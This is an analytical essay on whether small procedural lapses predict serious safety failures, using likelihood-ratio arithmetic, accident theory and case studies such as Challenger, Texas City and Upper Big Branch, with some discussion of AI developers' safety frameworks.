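# Do small procedural lapses predict serious safety failures?

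## What the question is and how a warning sign is tested

Safety rules in hazardous work mostly require small steps, such as testing the alarm every month, recording the inspection, and sending the report by the thirtieth. Organizations often miss these steps, usually without any harm. Regulators, insurers and the public have to decide whether a missed step is a reason to expect a serious failure from the same organization. Researchers have studied this question in mines, trucking firms, hospitals and company accounts, and it now comes up about the companies that build advanced AI.

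An AI developer's safety framework is its published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for responding when they cross set thresholds. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported that it had finished a set of tests three days later than its framework required. It judged the risk from the delay minimal. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* (2026), by a critic of the company, discusses a different lapse. The critic thought the details hardly mattered in themselves, but that getting easy things right predicts getting hard things right.

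These two judgements answer different questions. Anthropic was estimating how much danger the delay created, while the critic was asking what sort of organization misses its own deadlines. A delay can be harmless and still be a warning sign, just as a mild cough can be a symptom of serious illness. The dispute is over whether small lapses are warning signs, and how strong they are.

### The terms

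A procedural lapse is a failure to complete a required test, report, record or notice, or to meet a deadline, when that failure causes no harm by itself. For example, a landlord might miss the yearly inspection of a gas boiler. A paperwork lapse is a procedural lapse that involves only a document or a deadline, and no physical or technical safeguard. The landlord would commit one by having the boiler inspected on time but sending the tenants their certificate two weeks late.

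Some laws make a similar distinction. Washington State's *RCW 34.05.110 Violations of state law or agency rule by small businesses* defines a "paperwork violation" as a breach of a rule about collecting, posting or keeping information. State agencies must waive the fine for a small business's first paperwork violation, with exceptions that include a potentially significant threat to health or the environment. Some such exception is hard to avoid because paperwork violations are hard to tell apart from more serious lapses in practice. Someone reading only the file can't tell whether an unrecorded inspection was done.

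A serious failure is an event that involves deaths, major damage or loss of control, or easily could have. A boiler that fills a flat with carbon monoxide counts even if the tenants were away. The definition includes near misses because luck often separates them from disasters. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, makes this point about chemical plants in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006).

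A leading indicator is something measured before harm occurs that changes the estimated chance of harm. The share of a landlord's boilers overdue for inspection might be one. A more famous example comes from the rock band Van Halen, whose 1982 tour contract, quoted in TheWrap, demanded backstage M&Ms with "ABSOLUTELY NO BROWN ONES". The singer, David Lee Roth, later said the clause tested whether a venue had read the whole contract. According to the passage of his autobiography in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Did Van Halen Demand Concert Venues Remove Brown M&Ms*, the band arrived with nine trucks of equipment where three were standard, and some venues had girders that could not hold the weight. It is plausible that brown M&Ms predicted such problems, but to test this, someone would have to count the venues with brown M&Ms and sound girders, and the venues with neither.

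Safety professionals use "leading indicator" more loosely. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found that the British guide and an influential inquiry into a refinery explosion both applied the label inconsistently. He separates three things a plant can count: how many safety tests it does on schedule, how many items fail those tests, and how many items fail in use. Procedural lapses belong to the first count. A plant can fall behind on its tests while all its equipment works, or test on time and find that much of it is broken. Hopkins also explains that catastrophes at a single site are too rare to yield a meaningful rate, so its managers have to count something that happens more often.

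### Predicting, causing and preventing

Lapses predict failures if organizations with lapses go on to fail more often than organizations without them, whether or not anyone knows why.

The claim that lapses cause failures is stronger than the claim that they predict them. A missed inspection might cause a failure by leaving a gas leak undiscovered. Or a landlord who skips a year without trouble might skip the next one too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from a rule as acceptable because nothing bad followed. Another possibility is the common-cause explanation, in which small lapses and large failures both come from one underlying weakness in the organization. For example, a landlord who is short of money may skip inspections and also buy the cheapest boilers, which then poison people. Lapses would then predict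 failures quite well, but fixing the lapses alone would not prevent the failures.

Whether punishing lapses prevents failures is a separate question. A landlord fined for late certificates may hire a clerk to send them on time but keep the bad boilers, and the certificates would then no longer help anyone tell good landlords from bad. Or the fine may frighten the landlord into replacing everything. Only a comparison of outcomes with and without the punishment could show which happens. Medicine applies this standard to screening. In its position on whole-body screening CT scans (2008), the College of Radiology, Academy of Medicine of Malaysia, counts a screening test as effective only if it significantly reduces deaths from the disease, and sees no point in screening where no effective treatment exists.

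Successful prevention can also make lapses look like useless predictors of failure. If inspectors respond to every lapse by finding and repairing whatever is wrong, the sites with lapses stop failing.

The literature on leading indicators often fails to separate these claims. *Tracking Safety Leading Indicators to Improve DOT Employee Safety Performance* (2025), a National Academies review for US state transport departments, relays the view that such metrics can "predict and prevent accidents and injuries", as if one came with the other. The validation studies it describes are small. One compared 14 construction projects and found more injuries on those with the lowest indicator scores. Another followed three projects, and on one of them the injury rate fell from 18 per million working hours in May 2015 to 10 in July, after the firm hired a full-time safety manager. A change over two months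 on one site could easily be chance. If the drop was real, it is evidence for hiring safety managers, but it doesn't show that a score predicts accidents. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, recommends tracking leading metrics but says they are "not predictive of the future".

### A thousand sites

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 industrial sites will have a serious failure in the next few years. An overseer flags every site that has had a procedural lapse, then waits to see which sites fail. These numbers are invented but plausible.

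| | Later fails | Does not fail | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 12 | 196 | 208 |
| No lapse | 8 | 784 | 792 |
| All sites | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sites, with or without lapses, that fail in the period. Here it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a lapse is among sites that later fail than among those that do not. Lapses occurred at 12 of the 20 sites that failed (60%) and 196 of the 980 that did not (20%), so the ratio is 3. If the ratio were 1, a lapse would not help predict failure. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* explains that clinicians like this number because it sums up a test without reference to how common the disease is.

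The positive predictive value is the share of flagged sites that later fail, here 12 of 208, or 5.8%. Among unflagged sites, 8 of 792 fail, or 1.0%. The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second, about 5.7.

So a site with a lapse is nearly six times as likely to fail as a site without one. But 94% of the sites with a lapse never fail, and 8 of the 20 failures happen at sites without one. The same table can therefore be used to argue for or against lapses as a warning sign. Cancer researchers are familiar with this problem. *Quantification of population benefit in evaluation of biomarkers* cites work by Pepe and colleagues on how poorly a marker's association with a disease measures its value as a screening test.

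People find it hard to work out a positive predictive value from percentages. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, physicians got it right in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw the same information as counts.

The odds of failure after a warning sign equal the odds before it multiplied by the sign's likelihood ratio, a shortcut that *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* sets out for heart tests. Before any check for lapses, the odds of failure are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The invented lapse has a ratio of 3, so finding one raises the odds to 3 to 49, which is a probability of 3 in 52, or 5.8%. The heart test in that article has a similar ratio, just under 4. In a group where 8.4% of people have the irregular heartbeat the test detects, it gives 254 positive results per thousand people, and 188 of those are still false.

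A flagged site is more likely than not to fail only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 49. In *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) made the same calculation for suicide. At a base rate of 1%, raising the probability to 10%, 25% or 50% takes ratios of 11, 33 and 99, and they doubt that ratios this large are achievable. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found pooled ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. They calculate that a ratio of 10 gives a predictive value of 17% when the base rate is 2%, as in the example. A late form probably doesn't predict a safety failure better than an algorithm trained on medical records predicts suicide or self-harm.

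Several lapses are stronger evidence than one. If each has a ratio of 3 and they are independent, a second lapse moves the odds of failure to 9 to 49 (a 16% chance), a third raises the chance to 36%, and a fourth to 62%. Fewer signs are needed to reach a given probability when each sign is stronger, a result that *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* derives for repeated medical tests. This calculation overstates the risk when lapses share a cause. If one overworked clerk sent all four late reports, the fourth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

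Serious failures are rare, which makes the ratio hard to measure. Suppose 1% of the sites without lapses fail, and lapses double the risk. By Fanshawe and Fazel's calculation, a study would need more than 5,000 sites to detect the doubling reliably if half of them had lapses, and more than 14,000 if only a tenth did. Few industries have that many sites, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

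Fanshawe and Fazel argue that even a weak sign, one that raises the probability of a bad outcome from 1% to between 5% and 10%, can still be informative alongside a fuller assessment, particularly if responding to it takes few resources. In the example, an overseer who visits only the flagged sites makes about 17 visits for each site that will later fail, compared with 50 when choosing at random. That seems a fair reason to visit the 208 flagged sites, but it is a poor reason to close them.

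### Who looked, and where

The calculation depends on the 980 sites that did not fail, which accident investigators have no reason to visit. An investigator who visits only the 20 failed sites finds lapses at 12 of them and can truthfully write that most of the failures had warning signs. But if 588 of the 980 sound sites, the same 60%, also had lapses, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a lapse would not help predict failure. The investigator would still write the same report. This bias, which comes from searching only failed organizations for earlier lapses, is called outcome selection.

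Hopkins, drawing on research from the 1970s, writes that warning signs precede virtually every major accident. That may well be true, but it covers only cases that ended in failure. Hopkins makes modest use of the claim and thinks many such signs are too odd and ill-defined to serve as indicators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* draws its lessons for AI companies from eleven cases in other industries, all of them failures. It also uses "procedural failure" in a different sense, to mean a mismatch between an institution's policies and the procedures and training meant to carry them out.

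Adding sound sites for comparison gives the correct likelihood ratio but not the correct predictive value. If a researcher compares the 20 failed sites with 20 typical sound ones, lapses turn up at 12 of the failed sites and 4 of the sound ones, which gives the correct likelihood ratio of 3. But 12 of the 16 flagged sites are failures, so the predictive value appears to be 75% when the true figure is 5.8%. It is inflated because the researcher chose a sample in which half the sites had failed. Spittal and colleagues warn against this error, and their review includes a clear example. In a 2023 study by Edgcomb of 600 children in US emergency departments, nearly half were known self-harm cases, and the algorithm's predictive value was 90%. Its likelihood ratio was about 10, which would give a predictive value of 17% at a base rate of 2%.

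A lapse enters the record only if an inspector finds it or the organization reports it. After a disaster, investigators read every logbook, while a sound site may get a brief visit once a year. Suppose 60% of sites have lapses, whether or not they later fail, and investigators find all of them at the failed sites while routine inspectors find one in three at the sound ones. The recorded rates will be 60% and 20%, a likelihood ratio of 3 that comes entirely from the difference in searching. Inspectors who keep returning to the sites they distrust bias the figures in a similar way. HSE also warns that audits can be too infrequent to catch a rapid decline, so some lapses go unrecorded. The safest study design is to record lapses before anyone knows which sites will fail, and to look equally hard at all of them.

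Some lapses become known only because the company discloses them. Anthropic found its three-day delay in its own first review of how well it had kept to its rules. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes the company for three slips in training its models, and could do so because Anthropic had described them in its risk reports and in a system card, the document in which an AI developer reports a model's safety tests. Outsiders also keep commitment trackers, published records of whether AI developers do what they promised. These can show that a promised public document never appeared, but not that an internal test ran late, unless the company discloses it. A count of known lapses therefore reflects both carelessness and candour, and a ranking based on it could put the most honest company last.

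## Why a small lapse might, or might not, foretell a large failure

A late report does not itself cause a refinery explosion, so anyone who treats it as a warning of one must believe that something else connects the two. That connection determines which lapses an overseer should worry about and whether correcting them would help.

### One weakness behind both

Under the common-cause explanation, a shortage of staff, money or competent managers makes people both miss deadlines and overlook cracks in pipes. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, called such conditions latent failures and the mistakes of front-line workers active failures. *Patient safety and patient assessment in pre-hospital care*, a study plan inspired by Reason's work, lists poorly adapted equipment, a lack of resources and poor working schedules among the latent failures in health care. An exhausted ambulance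 crew, for example, might both leave a form blank and give the wrong dose.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found something similar when it investigated the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights. After a large piece did some damage in October 2002, managers set a deadline for corrective action, then postponed it until after the flight on which Columbia was lost. The board blamed a tight schedule and budget, which also left the engineering work on the foam incomplete. The postponed deadline fits the common-cause explanation. But the delay may also have helped cause the accident directly, because the deadline was for fixing the foam, and we can't separate the two explanations using a single case.

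When lapses and failures are linked only by a common cause, lapses are limited in how well they can predict failures. Take 1,000 sites again, and suppose 200 are understaffed. Suppose also that 6% of the understaffed sites will fail and 1% of the others, for 20 failures in all. Half of the understaffed sites and an eighth of the others have a lapse, and within each group a lapse makes no difference to the chance of failure. Then 100 understaffed sites have lapses, and 6 of them fail. Another 100 adequately staffed sites also have lapses, and 1 of them fails. So 7 of the 200 sites with lapses fail (3.5%), compared with 13 of the 800 without (1.6%).

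So a lapse doubles the estimated risk even though the lapses cause no harm. An overseer could estimate the risk more accurately by checking the staffing, since understaffed sites fail at six times the rate of the others. Once the overseer knows whether a site is understaffed, a lapse there doesn't change the estimate.

If small lapses and serious failures share a common cause, the subject of a lapse hardly matters. A refinery's overdue report on its staff canteen would warn of problems with its pressure vessels. Lapses should also occur in clusters, and correcting them without addressing that cause would not prevent serious failures.

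### A missing layer of defence

Reason also gave the best-known explanation of how a missed step could directly cause a disaster, comparing an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes in each slice open and close, and that a hazard causes harm only when holes in all the slices line up. A skipped alarm test, for example, may leave a hole open for months.

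Suppose a plant has four defences against a gas leak, and each fails independently one time in ten. One leak in 10,000 then gets past all four. If one defence is out of action, one leak in 1,000 gets through. With ten leaks a year, the plant would go from one disaster in 1,000 years to one in 100 years. The managers would probably not notice this tenfold increase in risk during their careers.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a basic problem with layered defences in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He observed that a breach of one defence "has no immediate, visible effect", and that whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on shortcuts that other people are taking elsewhere. It is also optimistic to assume that the four defences fail independently. If a budget cut doubles the failure rate of each one, the risk that all four fail together goes up sixteenfold,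 so a common cause can lead to an accident by making missed safeguards more frequent.

If a lapse matters only because a safeguard is missing, an untested gas alarm is a warning until someone tests it, and a late canteen report is not a warning. Some documents are safeguards too, such as a note telling the next shift that a valve is open. During Columbia's last flight, managers discussed the foam strike at a meeting on January 24. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the official minutes did not mention it, so anyone relying on them would not have learned about the strike. The omission probably made little difference, because the managers at the meeting had already dismissed the danger.

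### Challenger and the slow change of standards

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from an earlier shuttle disaster. Challenger disintegrated 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew, because rubber O-ring seals failed in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission found that NASA had kept flying despite repeated damage to the O-rings, and that managers had overridden engineers who warned against launching in the cold. Vaughan was looking for a case of organizational rule-breaking, and told Columbia Magazine that this one had looked like "a typical case of misconduct" (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

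Vaughan changed her mind about the Challenger accident while researching it in the archives. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, written for wildland firefighters, Vaughan (1997) argues that the decisive step came years before the launch. The engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When they found some, they analysed it, concluded that a second ring would hold if the first one failed, and accepted the damage. They used that decision as a precedent for judging the next flight. Over time they accepted more damage, although each decision looked reasonable by itself.

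The warnings were also hard to interpret. After a flight with damage, the engineers would fix something, and several clean flights would follow. The worst damage up to that point came in January 1985, after three nights of around 20°F, but the engineers thought such a cold spell was unlikely to happen again. By the middle of that year, the rings were eroding on every flight. A new procedure for positioning the rings made erosion more likely, so the engineers expected it and took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

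The day before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F. Their charts were inconsistent, and some reused data that had earlier supported launches. The company's managers reversed the recommendation, and Challenger took off at 36°F.

Challenger is a poor example of a procedural lapse, though people often cite it to show that small lapses lead to disaster. Vaughan found that "NASA managers abided by every NASA launch decision rule", and concluded that the problem was conformity. NASA's staff had analysed, recorded and approved each departure of the O-rings from their design, so an overseer counting missed steps would probably have been reassured. Staff had even downgraded the joint in the official list of critical items, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, and in the month before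 the launch they closed it out of the problem-reporting system.

Vaughan thinks the rules may even have contributed. Engineers believed that by following every procedure they had done all they could for safety, and they worked evenings and weekends to get through the paperwork.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern in NASA's treatment of the foam, but its finding is not independent support for Vaughan's theory because, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) points out, she largely wrote the relevant chapter.

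Industry often uses the term more simply. The *Self evaluation tool* from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes people who knowingly violate a limit, suffer no bad consequences, and find the next violation easier. This version is plausible and does cover procedural lapses. Challenger is not evidence for it, but experiments on gradual rule-breaking can test it.

### Drift toward the edge

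In Rasmussen's theory, work takes place in a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the firm goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and workers push it away from exhaustion, so both tend to push it toward accidents.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Several people had made it less safe without seeing the full situation. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability, and the operations managers had put the crew under time pressure. Rasmussen thinks that if someone had prevented the final error in a case like this, a different error would probably have set off the accident later.

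Rasmussen thinks that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike just by following them. After any accident, he says, it will be easy to find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did. If he is right, the useful warning for overseers is a change over time rather than a broken rule. For example, tests that used to run a day late might now run a month late.

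On April 14, 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational researcher, attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", in which what people do slowly moves away from what the written procedure requires.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines three apparent lapses by the helicopter crews. It found that the crews had official permission to enter the no-fly zone before fighters had swept it, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The crews also stayed on the wrong radio frequency, a practice that staff had presented to the operation's commander as a safety measure because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The third apparent lapse was transmitting the wrong identification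 code.

The two groups' procedures no longer matched, and an inspector who checked only the helicopter unit could easily have missed the mismatch. According to later testimony, the helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, which was a much better warning than a wrong frequency.

Drift can also be an improvement. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who thinks variation in how people work usually produces "a drift to success" as they learn to handle uncertainty. Such cases would not appear in the accident literature, because researchers choose its cases by their outcome.

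### Cheap promises

The critic who thought one of Anthropic's small lapses was telling drew a different connection, arguing that if a company breaks a promise that was very easy to keep, there is little reason to expect it to keep a hard one.

Suppose a company keeps a promise if it values keeping it more than the cost, and breaks it otherwise. We then learn more when it breaks a cheap promise than when it keeps one. If it breaks a promise that would have cost $1,000 to keep, it values that promise at no more than $1,000. If it values all its promises about equally, it will also break one that costs $10 million. But if it keeps the $1,000 promise, we learn only that it values the promise at more than $1,000, and it may still break the $10 million one.

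The argument that small lapses foretell large failures is weakest where it assumes that a company values all its promises about equally. People who are late for minor appointments usually still keep important ones. A company may likewise treat a publication date as a formality and a test for dangerous capabilities as essential.

The company may also have forgotten. In that case, the lapse is evidence about its competence, and the argument becomes the common-cause explanation. The company's response helps to distinguish forgetting from not caring, because a company that forgot can admit it and finish the job, while one that never cared has little reason to do either unless someone is watching.

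### The wrong hazard

An organization can be careful about one danger and careless about another. This is a problem for the common-cause and credibility arguments, because both depend on a lapse in one area being evidence about the others.

Hopkins distinguishes personal safety (preventing falls, crushed hands and vehicle accidents) from process safety (preventing escapes of toxic or flammable material). Accidents of the first kind cause most injuries, so a plant's injury rate mainly reflects how well it prevents them. Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia had an impeccable injury rate before it exploded, although it was managing its major hazards badly. Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge flight safety by the staff injury rate. He cites the view that people confuse the two partly because they misread Heinrich's pyramid, a diagram relating minor accidents to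 major ones.

BP made this mistake before the explosion at its Texas City refinery. A newsletter from AIChE (2014) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that BP's reliance on injury rates "significantly hindered its perception of process risk". The refinery's numerous fires and several hundred leaks in a single year were better evidence of that risk.

Hopkins's reasoning could plausibly be extended to inspections, so that overdue ladder inspections would predict falls and overdue valve inspections would predict explosions. But his evidence is about injuries, and his cases are plants that exploded. These cases show that a plant with few injuries can still explode, but not that injury rates have no predictive value.

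### Rules that do not fit the job

If safe organizations break as many rules as dangerous ones, lapses don't predict accidents. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, says this may well be the case. He dismisses findings of broken rules before accidents as a result of selecting cases by their outcome, and elsewhere he describes organizations as having "messy interiors" whether or not they are heading for an accident.

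In one of his examples, an aircraft mechanic may have half an hour to get a plane ready for its next flight, with the right part at the other end of the airport. The supervisor believes a signature means the mechanic followed the procedure, but to the mechanic it means the job got done despite the obstacles. Colleagues admire the skill this takes.

Following the rules can also be dangerous. When smoke appeared in an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early. The captain insisted on working through the checklists first. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people aboard died. Dekker thinks workers can err either by failing to adapt a rule or by adapting it badly, and that pressure to comply makes the first error more likely. He does not claim that the co-pilot's plan would certainly have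 worked.

I find the maintenance example persuasive for maintenance work, but it applies less well to a requirement to send a report by the thirtieth, which rarely calls for improvisation.

Researchers could also check Dekker's main claim by counting. He cites earlier work for it but gives no figures of his own, so the likelihood ratio for broken rules could still be well above 1.

### Safety as performance

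Some researchers doubt that the required steps have much to do with danger. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, use "safety work" for what organizations do to manage safety and "the safety of work" for the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, though it may also prevent some injuries.

Some researchers divide safety work into four kinds, which a hostile blog post, *Smoke screen safety*, lists. Social safety work affirms that the organization values safety, demonstrated safety work proves this to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace. A missing machine guard, which is a lapse in physical safety work, seems much more likely to hurt someone than a late report, which is usually a lapse in demonstrated or administrative safety work.

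Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on the three kinds of safety work that do not change the workplace. They often could not say what their tasks were meant to achieve. A missing form may be a poor indicator of safety if the person who fills it in does not know what it is for.

Sociologists had made similar arguments about organizations in general. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal rules and structures partly because outsiders expect them to, then keep these separate from daily work so that neither interferes with the other. Michael Power made a related argument about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often check an organization's system of controls instead of the work itself, and that organizations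 learn to produce whatever auditors can check, so the audit becomes a ritual that reassures everyone but provides little information.

These are mostly arguments that a tidy record is weak evidence of safety, but a lapse could still be strong evidence of risk. Suppose almost any site can produce tidy paperwork, and only 20 of 1,000 have a lapse. If 20 of the 1,000 sites later fail, including 2 with lapses, then finding a lapse raises a site's estimated chance of failure from 2% to 10%. A tidy record lowers it only to 1.8%, because 18 of the 980 tidy sites also fail. But if tidy records gave no information at all, lapses couldn't either, because tidy sites would fail at the overall rate, and so would sites with lapses.

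### What each view predicts

These are the predictions of each view in its pure form. Real organizations may well fit several of them.

| View | Late form unrelated to the hazard | Missed test of a safeguard | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Predicts failure | Predicts failure about equally well | Mildly reassuring |
| Direct cause | Predicts nothing | Predicts failure until someone does the test | Reassuring if it covers the safeguards |
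| Drift | Predicts little by itself | Predicts failure if delays grow and people accept them | May hide approved departures |
| Credibility | Predicts other broken promises if the form was easy to send | Predicts other broken promises if the test was cheap | Weak evidence about costly promises |
| Separate hazards | Predicts nothing about this hazard | Predicts failure from this hazard | Reassuring only about the hazards it covers |
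| Ill-fitting rules | Predicts little | Predicts little, since safe sites deviate too | May hide how people really work |
| Ritual | Predicts nothing | Predicts failure only if the test affects the physical work | Not reassuring |

The most useful comparison is between late forms and missed alarm tests at the same organizations. If late forms predict explosions as well as missed tests do, the missing safeguard can't be the whole explanation. If only missed tests predict explosions, that is evidence against the common-cause and credibility explanations.

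The common-cause and credibility explanations are harder to tell apart, because a late form can be a warning under either. Studying companies with plenty of staff and money would help, since a shortage is less likely to explain their lapses. Testing for drift requires several years of records, including the waivers and exceptions that turn a departure from the rules into an approved practice.

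## What accident investigations found in the paperwork

Accident reports are the most detailed evidence on whether earlier lapses were connected to a serious failure, because investigators read the logbooks, question the staff and test the wreckage. In some accidents, the lapse removed a protection that would probably have stopped the failure. In others, the lapse concerned a different danger. In still others, the organization's record looked excellent until the day of the accident.

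### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were working in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent equipment.

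The written startup procedure told operators to fill the tower to about 6.5 feet and then send liquid to storage. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), found that this procedure was out of date. The refinery had changed the unit's equipment and the way it ran without updating the instructions. They also gave no advice on the sudden swings in liquid level that operators often faced. Managers still certified the procedure every year as current and complete.

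The false certificate contributed to the overfilling only indirectly, as part of the reason that operators stopped treating the procedure as instructions. Supervisors let them write "N/A" against any step and carry on in their own way. The operators overfilled the tower because they knew that letting it run too low could wreck a furnace, and they did not know that overfilling it was dangerous. Dekker describes a similar situation, in which workers adapt a rule that does not fit the job, but here the adaptation was bad.

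On the day of the explosion, a trainee followed a trainer's orders to tick off the step on adequate staffing, although nobody had assessed the staffing. The tower's gauge was miscalibrated and could measure only the bottom nine feet. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet. A separate alarm failed to sound, and the window for checking the level by eye was too dirty to see through. Staff had reported faults in the gauge and the window before the startup.

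In 2004, BP's own auditors found that 20% of the refinery's open safety actions were overdue and that the engineering documents for many relief valves had been missing for about ten years. The refinery closed 95% of its process safety actions in 2002, but only 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the rate had fallen since the company stopped counting it toward bonuses.

At least one overdue action concerned the danger that killed people. A 2001 review recommended that managers consider requiring a supervisor for every planned startup. The action was due by December 21 that year but was still open in 2005. On the morning of the explosion, the supervisor who knew the unit left for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of it took over. An experienced supervisor might have noticed that liquid was going into the tower but not coming out.

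Many people knew the refinery was in trouble. In January 2005, consultants warned managers of a "check the box" habit, in which staff completed a form and then forgot about the risk. The refinery's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP executives had considered stepping in, but held back because the injury rate was improving.

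In 1992 the federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), cited a similar vent system at the refinery, then owned by Amoco, as unsafe. OSHA withdrew the citation in a settlement, and Amoco did not connect the vent to a flare, which would have burned off the vapor safely. OSHA inspected the refinery again after later deaths there but did not recognize the risk of a catastrophe. After the explosion, it found 301 willful violations and fined BP $21 million.

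An overseer could have seen that Texas City was dangerous without the paperwork. Twenty-three people had died there in the previous 30 years. The vent stack had released flammable material eight times before, and leaks across the refinery had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The late actions and false certificates were consistent with these signs, but it is hard to say how much more an overseer would have learned from them.

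Unusually, CSB also looked at startups that didn't end in an explosion. It had computer records of 19 startups of the tower over five years, including the fatal one. Operators filled the tower above the range of the gauge in 15 of them, including the fatal one, so the same lapse occurred in 14 of the 18 startups without an explosion, or 78%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so overfilling would have been almost no help in predicting which startup would explode. Overfilling for more than an hour was a better predictor. It happened in 8 of the 19 startups, including the fatal one, which gives a ratio of about 2.6, though a ratio based on one explosion is weak evidence.

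These figures compare startups at one unit, but an overseer usually has to compare sites. A refinery where operators always overfill the tower may be much more dangerous than one where they never do, even if nobody can predict the day of the accident. According to the CSB, an independent panel chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, including "toleration of serious deviations from safe operating practices". Only one of the five had suffered this kind of disaster. But the panel examined only BP, and only after the explosion, so we can't tell from its findings whether other companies' refineries were any better.

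### Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates mines, found that a cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays had ignited some methane (Page, Watkins and colleagues, *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*). The flame reached a larger pocket of methane, which exploded and threw coal dust into the air. The dust caught fire, and the flames spread through the mine, killing miners as far as 5,000 feet away.

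Mines prevent the last stage by spreading crushed limestone, called rock dust, over the coal dust so that it cannot burn. Of the 1,353 dust samples the investigators took in the area the explosion affected, 90.5% contained too little rock dust to comply with the law.

Some of the lapses before the explosion were tiny. The law required the mine to examine one airway every seven days, and in early 2010 it commonly did so every eight or nine. Others were much worse. One examiner, whose job included checking the air behind the coal face, had not switched on a gas detector for more than two weeks. In the weeks before the explosion, nobody tested for methane at the end of the coal face where the explosion began.

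The staff who examined the conveyor belts filled in their forms. In the month before the explosion, they recorded that one belt needed rock dust on 96% of working shifts and another on 99%. The mine often did nothing about it for many shifts in a row. A separate book for the airways listed more than 75 hazards between January and March, with only six marked as corrected. An overseer who checked only whether these books were complete would have found little wrong and missed the entries showing that the mine was full of fuel for an explosion.

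Massey Energy, the company that owned the mine, also kept hazards out of the official examination books. Foremen noted them in internal production and maintenance reports, which inspectors did not see. On March 1, for example, a maintenance report described workers removing water sprays from the cutting machine and running it without them for the rest of the shift, but the official book did not mention this. Five weeks later, the machine was missing seven sprays when it ignited the methane. A mine operator may legally keep two sets of books, as Safety+Health's *MSHA* explains, but must record hazards in the official one.

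Leaving a hazard out of the official book after recording it elsewhere is more worrying than forgetting a form, because the company knew about the hazard. An inspector who sees only the official book cannot tell the two apart.

Massey also reported too few injuries. MSHA audited the figures after the explosion and arrived at these rates of non-fatal accidents that cost working days:

| Year | National rate | Rate the mine reported | Rate after MSHA's audit |
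|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2007 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 2008 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 2009 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 10.2 |

Even the reported injury rate at Upper Big Branch was worse than the national rate in three of the four years. That record was a warning, unlike the good injury record that had reassured executives about Texas City.

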